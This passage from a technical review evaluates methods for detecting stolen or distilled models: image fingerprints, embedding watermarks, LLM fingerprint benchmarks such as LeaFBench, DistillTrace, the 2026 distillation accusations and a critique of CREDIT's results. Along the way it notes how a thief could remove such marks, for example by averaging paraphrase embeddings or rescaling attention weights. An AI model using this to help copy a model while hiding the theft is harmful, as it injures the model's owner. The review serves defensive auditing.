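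The way Guan and colleagues simulated theft probably contributes. The victim had not trained on the thief's half of CIFAR-10, and it mislabelled about one in eight unseen images. The thief trained the copies on all of the victim's answers, including the wrong ones, so the copies were trained to repeat its mistakes. A thief who queried images from the victim's own training set, where the victim is rarely wrong, would collect fewer mistakes to train on.

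The stolen models in SACBench also vary less than those in ModelReuse, which Godinot and colleagues think could make fingerprints look better than they are. Guan and colleagues' results on a second dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, give some reason for caution about SAC's lead. On CIFAR-10, SAC had an AUROC of 1.00 on plain extraction, while an older method based on adversarial examples had 0.83 for extraction with labels and 0.90 for extraction with probabilities. On Tiny-ImageNet, both methods had 1.00. After adversarial training, the entangled watermark had 1.00 on Tiny-ImageNet and the two versions of SAC had about 0.92.

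SACBench's scenario is still plausible, since a thief could have fresh images of the right kind. Its copies trained on the victim's probabilities reached 84% to 87% accuracy, close to the victim's own. In ModelReuse, however, Li and colleagues found that the extracted copies were less accurate than the other reused models and had taken over little useful knowledge. Those copies are hard to recognise partly because they are poor, and an owner loses less by missing one. A harder benchmark would be more informative if its stolen models were also accurate enough to be useful to a thief.

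### What the study leaves out

The thieves in both collections did not know which test they would face. Godinot and colleagues name robustness against thieves who adapt to the test as an open problem, and their own baseline is clearly vulnerable to them. A thief with correct labels for some images could use them to correct the victim's answers, which would remove some of the shared mistakes and might also improve the copy. The thief would struggle to recognise the test while it was under way, though, because the queries are ordinary photographs.

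The study also lists ways to disguise a stolen model without changing its weights, such as compressing incoming images or adding noise to its answers, but neither collection includes models disguised in these ways. All the models are image classifiers, and Godinot and colleagues leave other kinds of data to future work.

Guan and colleagues trained only 20 innocent models, too few to estimate a false positive rate near 5% precisely. The table is therefore more reliable for ranking the methods than for estimating how often each would flag an honest competitor's model as stolen.

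### Image tests since the study

Godinot, Tredan and colleagues (2025) repeat in their conference poster that existing benchmarks are too simple, and they announce new ones. The poster's code example runs a collection called TinyImageNetModels. However, the 2026 image tests that include the baseline come from designers of rival fingerprints, who trained their own models.

The largest of them, by Yang and colleagues, used 120 stolen and 120 independent models per task, and the baseline no longer matched the best method. Its AUROC was 0.723 on CIFAR-10 (fifth of seven methods) and 0.802 on CIFAR-100 (fourth). The new fingerprint, AnaFP, reached 0.957 and 0.893.

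AnaFP addresses the question that IPGuard settles by trial and error, namely how far beyond the boundary a query should lie. It finds the smallest change that alters the victim's answer to a training image, of length d, and stretches that change by a factor τ with

1 + 2ε / (g × d) < τ < m / (2L × d).

ε is the largest shift that a thief's modifications cause in the victim's scores, and g is how steeply the victim's preference changes at the boundary. m is the smallest margin by which innocent models prefer the original class, and L is the fastest rate at which their scores change. A modified copy may lose the fingerprint below the lower limit, and an innocent model may share it above the upper limit.

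Nobody can measure these quantities over all possible models, so Yang and colleagues estimated them from six stolen and six independent ones. No query satisfied both limits under strict estimates, so they replaced the near-worst values for the independent models with medians and got 56 usable queries. The theory therefore guides the search but doesn't guarantee the result.

Detection was still weakest on extracted models. On distilled copies, AnaFP had an AUROC of 0.756 and the baseline 0.616, and IPGuard was lower than both. When the thief pruned the victim before distilling it, AnaFP had 0.689 and the baseline 0.636, which was the best result among AnaFP's six rivals. AnaFP had some advantage here because the stolen models used to design it included distilled ones, whereas the baseline needs no other models to choose its queries.

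The baseline also did worse on fine-tuned models, with an AUROC of 0.848, although it had caught every fine-tuned model in the earlier study. The two papers have no models in common. Either more aggressive fine-tuning or innocent models that resemble the victim more closely would explain the drop.

*IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also discusses the baseline, but describes it as a way of making adversarial examples from misclassified images. That matches one of the mixtures Godinot and colleagues tried, but the baseline itself sends the misclassified images unchanged. *IrisFP* places its own queries near the point where all the victim's classes meet, adds several slightly altered versions of each, and keeps the groups that best separate known stolen models from known independent ones.

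In *LiteGuard*, Yang and colleagues cite the study but omit the baseline from their CIFAR-100 comparison, where their method had an AUROC of 0.936 and the best rival had 0.845. The same four researchers wrote all three papers. Neither the AnaFP comparison nor the *LiteGuard* one includes SAC, which had the highest detection rates for extraction among the published methods Godinot and colleagues tested.

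## Text: embedding services, LeaFBench and the distillation accusations of 2026

A company that sells access to a text model may return written answers or embeddings. Customers use embeddings for search and as inputs to small classifiers. A thief can copy an embedding service by sending it ordinary sentences and training a new network to return the same embeddings. Designers of embedding watermarks have tested them directly against this kind of extraction, but most tests for chatbots leave it out.

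### Marks in embedding vectors

Most of these watermarks descend from EmbMarker, which Peng, Yi and colleagues introduced in *Are You Copying My Model?* (2023). The owner chooses 20 secret trigger words and one secret target vector t. If a customer's text contains k trigger words, the service mixes some of t into the text's true vector e and rescales the result to length 1:

marked vector = ( (1 − q)e + qt ) / ‖ (1 − q)e + qt ‖, where q = min(k, m) / m.

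With m = 4, the target t has a weight of one quarter in the vector returned for a text with one trigger word. For a text with four or more trigger words, the returned vector is t itself. If e and t are perpendicular, a single trigger word raises the cosine between the returned vector and t from 0 to about 0.32.

Peng and colleagues chose words that each occur in roughly 0.5% to 1% of texts. If the words occur independently, between 10% and 18% of ordinary texts contain at least one, so a copier's queries pick up the mark even if the copier doesn't know it exists. Ordinary queries don't pick up abstract-image watermarks, which is why copies so often lose them.

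To test a suspect, the owner needs embedding access to send it some texts made only of trigger words and others with none, then computes the cosine between each returned vector and t. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value from the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of cosines for the two sets of texts. Papers often also report the difference in squared distance, but this adds no information because the squared distance between vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 × cosine.

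On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, the copies' p-values were below 10⁻⁵, and on AG News, which sorts news items by topic, they were below 10⁻⁹. The average cosine differed by only about 0.04 on SST-2 and 0.13 on AG News, so the small p-values reflect a consistent shift more than a large one. With 20 texts of each kind, the lowest p-value the test can give is 2 / C(40, 20), or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. It gives this value whenever the two kinds separate perfectly, however strong the mark is.

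An innocent encoder could still produce a small p-value if the trigger words are related in meaning to the target and it therefore places them nearby. An owner could check for this by repeating the test on the same suspect with many other random sets of equally common words. Only the real trigger words should produce such a small p-value.

These results are now history, and thieves in later experiments removed the mark. Shetty, Teng and colleagues, in *WARDEN* (2024), erased the single target direction by comparing the service's vectors with those of another encoder, and proposed using several directions instead. In *WET* (2024), Shetty, Xu and Lau had the thief send several paraphrases of each text and average the vectors, which dilutes the effect of any one trigger word. Their own scheme has no triggers. It multiplies every vector by a secret matrix, and the owner later reverses the multiplication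 on the suspect's vectors to see whether the originals reappear. (The designers of CREDIT, a certified test, also tried theirs on Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.)

None of these tests works if the thief keeps the copied encoder out of sight and sells only a classifier built on it.

### How LeaFBench is built

The main shared benchmark for models that return written text is LeaFBench, which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *SoK: Large Language Model Copyright Auditing via Fingerprinting*. They assembled 149 suspect models from seven public base models with 1.1 to 14 billion weights: Llama 3.1, Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma 2, TinyLlama and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

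Only 65 of the suspects have distinct weights. They are the original base models, their instruction-tuned versions (trained to follow requests), and public models that others made from these by full or partial fine-tuning, quantization, merging with another model, or distillation. The other 84 are the seven instruction-tuned models, each run under twelve settings. The experimenters gave them role-playing instructions, made their word choice more or less random, let them look up documents, or tried to disguise them by rewording the questions or adding noise to the output scores.

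The study uses 13 of the original and instruction-tuned models as victims and compares each with all 149 suspects, for 1,937 pairs. It scores the methods by AUROC, partial AUROC up to 5% false positives, and Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart the average scores of related and unrelated pairs lie relative to their spread. It also reports accuracy and the detection rate at 1% false positives.

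Accuracy is misleading here. If every suspect from the victim's family counts as related, there are 279 related pairs, and a test that labelled every pair unrelated would be right 85.6% of the time. Two of the four query-only methods, LLMmap and TRAP, did worse, at 84.4% and 82.0%.

### Reading weights and reading answers

The simplest successful method, the Parameter Distribution Fingerprint (PDF), uses the suspect's weights rather than its answers. The weights come from the matrices in each layer's attention mechanism, the part of a language model that combines information from different words. For each layer, the tester computes the standard deviation of the numbers in a matrix. The tester then plots these values from the first layer to the last and correlates the suspect's curve with the victim's. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy's curve keeps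 the shape of the victim's, while a separately trained model's curve has a different shape.

The LeaFBench study introduces Sentence Embedding Fingerprinting (SEF) as a simple baseline that uses only queries. The tester asks the original and suspect models questions from four public sets, which cover reading with arithmetic, ethics, medicine and programming. A separate encoder turns each answer into a vector. The tester then averages each model's vectors and compares the two averages by cosine similarity. The result reflects what a model tends to write, and its owner can change that without stealing anything.

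Two other query-only methods appear in the results below. Model Equality Testing (MET) checks whether two models' answers to the same prompts could come from the same distribution. TRAP searches for a string of characters that makes the victim reply with a chosen number, then checks whether that string makes the suspect reply with the same number. The search requires the victim's weights, which the victim's owner has. REEF, like PDF, needs the suspect's internals, but compares the geometry of the internal vectors that the two models produce when processing the same text.

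### Results by kind of modification

The table gives the AUROC for each kind of suspect with its own weights.

| Suspect | PDF | REEF | MET | SEF | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.770 | 0.618 | 0.586 |
| Instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.725 | 0.631 | 0.757 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 0.981 | 0.843 | 0.505 | 0.542 | 0.619 |
| Partly fine-tuned | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.509 | 0.532 | 0.661 |
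| Quantized | 1.000 | 0.851 | 0.589 | 0.534 | 0.743 |
| Merged | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.568 | 0.578 | 0.670 |
| Labelled "distilled" | 1.000 | 0.843 | 0.561 | 0.516 | 0.567 |

PDF separated related from unrelated models perfectly for twelve of the thirteen victims, but its AUROC for the other, TinyLlama, was 0.877. HuRef, another weight-based method, was also weak only on TinyLlama. Over the whole benchmark, PDF detected 99.2% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate.

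That figure comes from models whose makers had no reason to hide the models' origins. A thief could double every query weight in one attention layer and halve every key weight. Attention depends only on the products of query and key weights, so the model's answers would stay the same, but the standard deviations of both sets of weights would change. LeaFBench doesn't test this weakness because its disguises alter questions and answers, not weights.

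Query-only methods did little better than chance on most suspects with modified weights. They did better when the suspect was the victim running under different settings, with AUROCs from 0.659 to 0.728 for MET and from 0.697 to 0.767 for TRAP. They did worse when the victim was a base model, probably because base models continue a prompt in more varied ways. For Mistral, TRAP scored 0.707 with the base model as victim and 0.881 with the instruction-tuned version.

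Their overall detection rates at 1% false positives lie between 23% and 36%. In at least a third of the related pairs (97 of no more than 279), the two models have the same weights because the victim is paired with itself, under either the same setting or a different one. A method could therefore reach these rates almost entirely by detecting unmodified copies. The near-chance results on fine-tuned models suggest that the methods did roughly that.

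### Why "distilled" does not mean extracted here

LeaFBench, like the Stemma benchmark, classes a distilled model by the weights it started from and not by its teacher, so the row of distilled models does not measure extraction. One of the seven models in that row is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-14B on text from its own R1 model. LeaFBench counts it as derived from Qwen and does not include R1 among the victims.

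PDF's perfect score on these models therefore shows only that it can recognise a student's original weights after further training. If the owner of R1 ran the test, it would detect nothing. The study defines a derived model as one that inherits a substantial part of the victim's learned weights, which excludes models made purely by extraction.

The low scores of the query-only methods are harder to interpret. They may be low because training on a teacher's answers moved the students' behaviour away from their base model and towards the teacher. But ordinary fine-tuning lowered the scores about as much, and seven distilled models are too few to draw much from a small difference between the rows.

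### Estimating a gradient by swapping words

Shao and colleagues later tried to close the gap between tests that use a model's weights and tests that use its answers. Their method, ZeroPrint, compares how the answers change when the question changes slightly, rather than the answers themselves. They tested it on LeaFBench, which four of them also worked on.

The tester starts with two unfinished pieces of code and asks the model to complete them. For each one, the tester makes four variants by replacing some words with close synonyms. That gives ten prompts, and the tester sends each of them 20 times to average out randomness, for 200 queries in total. An encoder turns every prompt and every answer into a vector of 768 numbers. For variant j, let Δxⱼ be the change in the prompt's vector and Δyⱼ the change in the average answer's vector. The tester then finds the matrix J that minimises

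Σⱼ ‖Δyⱼ − JΔxⱼ‖² + α‖J‖²,

averages the matrices from the two pieces of code, and correlates the result with the victim's.

The theoretical case for this approach uses a single artificial neuron, Y = f(WX + K), with a random input X of variance σ². Fisher information measures how precisely an observation can pin down an unknown quantity, here the weight W. Write c₁ and c₂ for the first and second derivatives of f at K. To a first approximation, the output Y carries information 2/W², while the gradient dY/dX carries

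8/W² + c₁² / (c₂²W⁴σ²),

which is more than four times as much. The calculation treats X as noise that the observer cannot see, however. An owner who tests a suspect writes the query and so knows X. For a known X other than zero and an invertible f, one output would already determine W exactly. The theorem does not show that gradients are more informative in the situation where an owner would use them.

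The estimate also rests on little data. J has nearly 590,000 entries (768 × 768), and each piece of code supplies only four pairs of changes to fit them. The penalty α‖J‖² sets J to zero in every direction that the four word swaps did not cover, so in practice the fingerprint records how the model's answers changed in response to eight small edits.

| Method | AUROC | Partial AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives |
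|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPrint | 0.720 | 0.683 | 36.6% |
| TRAP | 0.712 | 0.625 | 22.7% |
| MET | 0.661 | 0.658 | 32.9% |
| REEF (needs internals) | 0.896 | 0.832 | 63.4% |

ZeroPrint narrowly leads the query-only methods. Its AUROC is 0.008 higher than TRAP's, which varied by 0.027 between runs. MET caught 35.6% in the original LeaFBench experiments, within about a point of ZeroPrint. The choice of prompts made a bigger difference than the choice between these methods. ZeroPrint's AUROC fell to 0.622 when trivia questions replaced code, and rose to 0.778 when the number of variants per piece of code was increased to 14, which takes 600 queries.

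Shao and colleagues also reworded the questions sent to the model and added noise to its output scores. The disguised models still had a similarity of 0.865 to 0.913 with the originals, but whether that is enough to identify a copy depends on how high unrelated models score. In retests with stronger attacks, Nasery and colleagues (2025) defeated ten recent language-model fingerprints with little loss of model quality.

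### Tests aimed at the teacher

The owner of a text service who plans ahead can watermark the text itself. In a common scheme, a secret rule marks a share γ of the vocabulary as "green" before each word, and the service slightly favours green words. A student that learns from enough of this text may favour them too. The owner counts the green words g among T words written by the suspect and computes

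z = (g − γT) / √( γ(1 − γ)T ).

With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 1,000 words should contain about 250 green words. A count of 300 gives z = 3.65 and a p-value of about 0.0001, if repeated phrases do not inflate the count. In *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, Huang, Tong and Chen (2026) cite two earlier groups who found or tested for such inherited marks, but object that the owner must plant the mark before the theft and that planting it may make the service worse.

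Huang and colleagues' test, DistillTrace, needs no mark and is one of the few recent tests designed to identify a model's teacher instead of its base model. They worked with multimodal models, which answer questions about images as well as text. They trained four small models on the answers of four larger teachers, using four datasets, with one student for each combination and 64 students in all.

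DistillTrace assumes that a teacher model assigns unusually high probabilities to its student's answers. The tester sends the suspect a question, then uses the teacher to calculate the probability p of each token, or word fragment, in the suspect's answer, given the question and the preceding tokens. The answer's score is the average of log(p / (1 − p)). Easy questions produce high scores for all models, so the tester also scores answers from several unrelated reference models and subtracts their average. The test needs only text from the suspect, because the probabilities come from the teacher, which is the owner's model.

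A Wilcoxon signed-rank test combines the differences from all the questions by ranking them by size, ignoring their signs, and adding up the ranks of the positive ones. For example, if four questions gave differences of 0.9, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the positive ones would have ranks 4, 3 and 2, which add up to 9 out of a possible 10. If the signs were random, the sum would be 9 or more in 2 of the 16 possible combinations of signs, so p = 0.125.

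Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.851 with 200 questions and four reference models. Seven older fingerprints, including PDF, REEF, MET and SEF, scored between 0.494 and 0.514 on the same distilled models. This is direct evidence that tests which find shared weights very well can miss extraction completely, a failure that the LeaFBench labels hide.

DistillTrace is still far from reliable enough to support an accusation. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 21 of 64 distilled models (32.8%). With one reference model, it detected 17. Changing the system instructions reduced the detection rate to 12.3%, and changing the sampling settings reduced it to 10.3%. A thief can easily change both.

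The p-value has the same weakness that undermined dataset inference. If an innocent model happens to share the teacher's style, asking more questions only strengthens the false evidence. Some students in the experiment may also have resembled their teachers before distillation, since student and teacher came from the same developer. Gemma-3-4B learned from Gemma-3-12B, and Qwen2-VL-2B learned from Qwen3-VL-8B. For such pairs, the most informative comparison is with the same student before distillation.

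The test also needs questions close to the ones the thief used. An outsider would struggle to find these, but a company with good records can look up what a suspicious customer asked.

Huang and colleagues developed a second method, AttnPrint, for derived models. It measures how strongly the words in a prompt draw on each part of an image, keeps the smooth component of that pattern and compares its strength layer by layer. On the derived models, it reached an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.978 for HuRef.

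It was designed partly because HuRef gives a similarity of 0.97 between Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which two developers trained separately to handle images. Both models contain the same Qwen3 language model, so this result is right if the owner wants to protect the language model but wrong if the owner wants to protect the complete multimodal system.

### The accusations of February and September

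In February 2026, the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax, through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts included requests that Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would make good training material for a reasoning model.

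All the evidence Anthropic names concerns the customers and their traffic. It linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and that the Moonshot data matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release.

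Anthropic published no test of any of the three companies' models. It could not have tested MiniMax's model at first, because it detected the campaign before the model was released. It also did not release the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. TechInformed reported that, when its article appeared, none of the three companies had responded publicly to the allegations or to requests for comment.

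In April, a White House memo then accused actors, mostly Chinese, of copying American models through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names the same three companies and adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI.

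The agencies describe billions of tokens extracted over millions of requests, and how those requests arrived, including through resellers that hide a customer's identity. They list the American models and the skills that each company allegedly targeted. In the section that attributes the campaigns, they report no test of the Chinese models and no replies from the companies.

Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, called the company-level detail unusually specific, but some of the dates conflict. The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which followed in September. R1 came out in early 2025, so it could not have been distilled from either. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models,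 but the advisory does not say so.

They advise American companies that suspect distillation to alter their answers subtly, so that the copier gains less. The watermarking method DAWN also alters answers, to recognise the copy afterwards, and a company could do both at once. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures.

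### Several teachers and a shared web

Traffic records can show that an accused company obtained the answers, and testing one of its models might show that the model learned from them. But the models described in the accusations are quite unlike the student models that researchers have tested so far.

Huang and colleagues gave each student one teacher, but the advisory lists models from four American developers as sources for DeepSeek and for Moonshot. Each source would leave a weaker trace than it would alone. As a rough guide, if only a quarter of a suspect's answers show the victim's influence, the average difference in a test like DistillTrace shrinks to a quarter. Random error falls with the square root of the number of questions, so the owner would need about 16 times as many questions, or 3,200 instead of 200.

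An evaluator cannot distinguish between teachers by asking more questions if the teachers' outputs are similar. A student of GPT might resemble Claude more than the reference models do because of this similarity. To rule this out, an evaluator would need control models trained on the other teachers' answers but not on the victim's. Moonshot's alleged sources also include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to use, so some of the inherited traits could come from a lawful source.

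Influence can also pass through an intermediate model. Several of the "distilled" models in LeaFBench learned from the published reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. If R1 had learned from an American model, those distilled models might carry a faint trace of that model, although their makers never queried it.

The web creates a similar problem on a larger scale. People post chatbots' answers on forums and in public datasets, and developers collect this text for training, so almost any recent language model may have trained on some of the victim's answers. Strictly independent models, trained on none of these answers, are therefore hard to find, and a test that detected every trace would flag most of the industry's models. Reference models correct for this only if they were trained on about as much of the victim's text as an innocent suspect would have been.

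In principle, an owner could avoid much of this by randomising. Whenever a suspicious account sends a question, the service could generate two answers, return one at random and keep the other private. The owner could later check whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to the returned answers than to the private ones. A model trained on neither set should show no consistent difference, whatever its style or the other models it learned from, because the returned answers were chosen at random.

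The check requires the suspect model's probabilities, which anyone can compute if the accused company has published the model's weights. It would work only for traffic that the owner had suspected in time, and only if the returned answers had not leaked onto the web. If a copier rewrote the answers before training, or used each one only once, the preference might be too small to measure.

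## CREDIT: a certified test and its perfect scores

DistillTrace catches only a minority of extracted models when false alarms have to be rare, and nothing in its design limits how often it wrongly flags an independent model. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) presented *CREDIT* at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, as a test that detects extracted models reliably and is certified, meaning that a proof bounds its error rates. On CIFAR-10, it separated stolen from independent models perfectly for four architectures, while the best of four older methods reached an AUROC of about 0.80.

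Those scores come from an apparently very small set of models and from reimplemented competing methods that don't behave like the originals. The proof also assumes that stolen and independent models are separated, which it would need to prove.

### Noise, shared information and a threshold

CREDIT measures how much a suspect model's embeddings reveal about the victim's embeddings of the same images. It therefore needs access to the suspect's embeddings and can't test a model that returns only labels or probabilities.

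The owner first adds noise to the victim. If f(x) is the victim's embedding of input x, the protected model uses

g(x) = f(x) + Z,

where each coordinate of Z is a random number from a normal curve with standard deviation σ. Customers and copiers alike get answers based on the noisy embedding.

The similarity measure is mutual information. For two quantities A and B with finitely many values, it is

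I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log( p(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) ) ), summed over all pairs of values.

Mutual information is zero if two quantities are independent. If two classifiers always agreed and their ten labels were equally common, their mutual information would be log 10 = 2.30.

Embeddings are long lists of continuous numbers, so their mutual information has to be estimated. CREDIT uses the KSG estimator, which looks at neighbours. It measures how far apart two images are in each model's embeddings and keeps the larger of the two distances. For each image i, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour by this measure, then counts how many images lie within that distance in the victim's embeddings (aᵢ) and in the suspect's (bᵢ). The estimate is

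ψ(k) + ψ(n) − average of [ ψ(aᵢ + 1) + ψ(bᵢ + 1) ],

where n is the number of images and ψ(m), the digamma function, is close to log(m − ½).

With 1,000 images and k = 3, a score near zero means each count is typically about 50. When the two models agree more on which images are close together, the counts are smaller and the score is higher. An extracted copy scored 2.29, which corresponds to counts of about 15. The highest possible score is about 5.3, which occurs when the same three images are nearest in both models.

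Noise limits how much any suspect can share with the protected victim. Two normal distributions with standard deviation σ and centres a distance D apart have a Kullback–Leibler divergence of D²/(2σ²). If Δ is the greatest distance between any two of the victim's embeddings, the mutual information is at most

β = Δ² / (2σ²).

The owner classifies a suspect as stolen if its score exceeds a threshold τ, which approaches a fixed fraction of β as the number of test images grows. According to Shen, in slides for *CREDIT*, τ rises with the number of queries Q that the copier may send, and falls with the number of test images and the length of the embeddings. The certificate then consists of two bounds:

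chance of a false alarm ≤ exp( −2nτ² / C² ),

chance of missing a copy ≤ exp( −2n(I* − τ)² / C² ),

where I* is the copy's true mutual information with the victim and C = 2(2k + 1) × log n. More noise lowers the ceiling and the threshold, so the first bound gets worse and the second improves. Shen and colleagues chose σ = 0.27 by trying a range of values and weighing the errors against the harm to the embeddings.

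### Results on images, graphs and text

The image experiments used ResNet-50, VGG-16, DenseNet and GoogLeNet. The thief queried the protected model with a random part of its own training set and trained a copy on the outputs. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 and, in brackets, the protected model's loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
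| Backdoor watermark | 0.59 (17.6) | 0.52 (14.6) | 0.74 (32.9) | 0.80 (5.6) |
| Entangled watermark | 0.51 (5.5) | 0.63 (3.4) | 0.49 (7.1) | 0.62 (1.3) |
| IPGuard | 0.41 (4.6) | 0.61 (2.4) | 0.68 (3.9) | 0.51 (1.9) |
| UAP | 0.52 (11.0) | 0.67 (9.3) | 0.72 (18.5) | 0.80 (3.1) |
| CREDIT | 1.00 (1.0) | 1.00 (0.5) | 1.00 (0.8) | 1.00 (0.2) |

On CIFAR-100, CREDIT cost between 0.6 and 1.2 points of accuracy, but the experiments include no detection scores for that dataset.

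The method's summary for general readers claims much stronger verification "across image, graph, and language tasks". However, the graph experiments measure only accuracy, and Shen's slides give verification scores only for the image architectures. The graphs, whose nodes and links describe a protein's structure, come from two collections, ENZYMES (600 graphs in six classes) and PROTEINS (1,113 graphs in two classes).

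Even the accuracy figures for graphs are weak evidence about the four rival watermarks. A GraphSAGE network with one of them, SurviveWM, classified 10.3% of ENZYMES graphs correctly, worse than the 16.7% expected from random guessing among six classes. On PROTEINS, the same combination was right 38.7% of the time, so reversing every answer would have raised its accuracy to 61.3%. A watermark that does this much damage would be useless in practice, so the results more likely reflect a faulty reimplementation than the method itself.

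The only text model tested was a Word2Vec model trained on STSb, a collection of sentence pairs rated for similarity. CREDIT again had an AUROC of 1.00, with a mutual information score of 1.23. It was not tested on a modern text-embedding service, a chatbot or tabular data.

### Rivals that no longer behave like themselves

Shen and colleagues wrote their own versions of all the rival methods because, they said, official code was not publicly available. However, Jia and colleagues had linked to public code for at least one of these methods, the entangled watermark, in their paper.

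The clearest sign of a mistake is in CREDIT's rebuilt version of IPGuard. The original IPGuard uses labels the victim model already gives, so it cannot reduce accuracy, as Cao and colleagues emphasise. The rebuilt version gives the fingerprint inputs random labels "for watermarking", and ResNet's accuracy falls from 95.7% to 91.1%. CREDIT apparently trains the victim on these random labels, which turns IPGuard into a watermark. The misinterpretation is surprising because Neil Zhenqiang Gong co-wrote both papers.

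Like other backdoor watermarks, the rebuilt version is easily lost in extraction. The original might still have done badly here, since it was weak on extracted copies in other evaluations, but these figures cannot show how badly.

UAP has a similar problem. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) takes its fingerprint from a single small pattern that changes a classifier's prediction when added to many images. This doesn't require changing the victim either. Yet in this comparison, ResNet's accuracy fell to 84.7% on CIFAR-10, and DenseNet's fell from 80.3% to 57.3% on CIFAR-100. The description mentions only generating the pattern and running the model on the fingerprint inputs. The accuracy figures may include images with the pattern added, which is supposed to cause mistakes.

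The two true watermarks do alter the victim, but their original versions reduced accuracy much less than the rebuilt ones. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), the source of the backdoor watermark, a CIFAR-10 model was 93.4% accurate without the mark and 93.8% accurate when trained with it from the start. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. The original owner mixed two of 100 abstract images into every training batch. The rebuilt version uses randomly generated inputs and lowers DenseNet's accuracy from 93.3% to 60.5%. For the entangled watermark, Jia and colleagues reported 85.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.8% for a plain watermark.

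CREDIT's claim to preserve accuracy best therefore depends on the rebuilt versions of IPGuard and UAP. Properly implemented, both would lose no accuracy, and CREDIT would rank behind them. The reported speeds also depend on these versions. Verification on ResNet took 23 seconds for CREDIT and 189 for IPGuard, but the rivals' times include training auxiliary models, which the original IPGuard doesn't need. The original spends most of its time finding inputs before verification. Cao and colleagues needed about 76 seconds to find each one for an ImageNet classifier.

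Better implementations of IPGuard and the backdoor watermark would still leave the comparison uneven, because CREDIT uses embeddings while the original versions of both methods need only labels. A more comparable baseline would also use embeddings, for instance by computing the distances between images in each model and correlating the two sets. SAC already compares outputs pairwise and could be adapted to do this. If such a simple score also separated the models perfectly, access to embeddings would explain CREDIT's result better than its use of mutual information does.

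### How many models were in the test

The descriptions give no count of the stolen and independent models, only "a large number." The scores suggest the number was small. An AUROC is the share of pairs ordered correctly, with ties counted as half, so its possible values depend on how many pairs there are.

Fifteen of the sixteen rival scores equal a whole number divided by 162, to the last printed digit. For example, the backdoor watermark's score of 58.64% on ResNet is 95/162, and its other scores are 84/162, 120/162 and 130/162. The one exception, 51.24%, is within 0.01 percentage points of 83/162. An arbitrary percentage would exactly match such a fraction less than 2% of the time.

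The simplest explanation is that there were 81 pairs, the number that nine stolen and nine independent models would give, and that some of them were tied. This is an inference. Three models of one kind and 27 of the other would also give 81 pairs, and 162 pairs without ties would fit too.

If there were nine stolen and nine independent models, a method that guessed at random would usually score between about 0.23 and 0.77. Only two of the sixteen rival scores lie outside that range, so the differences among the rivals mean very little. The chance of ranking all nine stolen models above all nine independent ones by luck is 1 in 48,620, so CREDIT's perfect score almost certainly reflects a real difference between the two groups. The score is much weaker evidence about false accusations, because accusing none of nine independent models is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 28%.

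MiSentry, a method for detecting whether someone has altered a deployed model, scores 47.30%, 54.88%, 59.20% and 61.44% in an extra comparison with the same rivals. None of these scores is a multiple of 1/162, so they may be averages of several runs or come from a different set of models.

### Why the ceiling does not identify a copy

The proof of the ceiling uses the data processing inequality, which says that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Both embeddings are computed from the same input X, so for any suspect h,

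I( h(X); g(X) ) ≤ I( X; g(X) ) ≤ β.

This argument holds whether or not h copied the victim, so the ceiling applies equally to a stolen model, a rival's independent model and a model for an unrelated task. A score between τ and β is evidence of theft only if models that were not stolen score below τ, and the inequality does not imply that they do.

A second theorem shows that the ceiling could not be much lower in general. Its proof uses a suspect that returns the input unchanged as its embedding. This suspect has learned nothing from the victim, but its mutual information with g is I(X; g(X)), the highest any suspect can have. Any network that gives every image a different embedding also reaches this maximum, since in principle the embedding identifies the image. True mutual information therefore cannot distinguish a copy from an innocent network of this kind.

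The measured scores can still differ, because with 1,000 images the estimator depends heavily on which images lie close together. In practice, CREDIT is better understood as a fingerprint that compares the geometry of two sets of embeddings. This comparison is reasonable, since a copy trained on the victim's answers may well inherit some of the victim's geometry. But the theorem is about true mutual information, so its guarantee does not apply to this geometric score.

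The scores reported for independent models also conflict with the theory. They lie between 0.040 and 0.049 as k varies from 3 to 10. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 classifiers with 95% accuracy agree on at least 90% of images. If each predicts the ten classes about equally often, their labels must share at least

log 10 − h(0.1) − 0.1 × log 9 = 2.30 − 0.33 − 0.22 = about 1.75,

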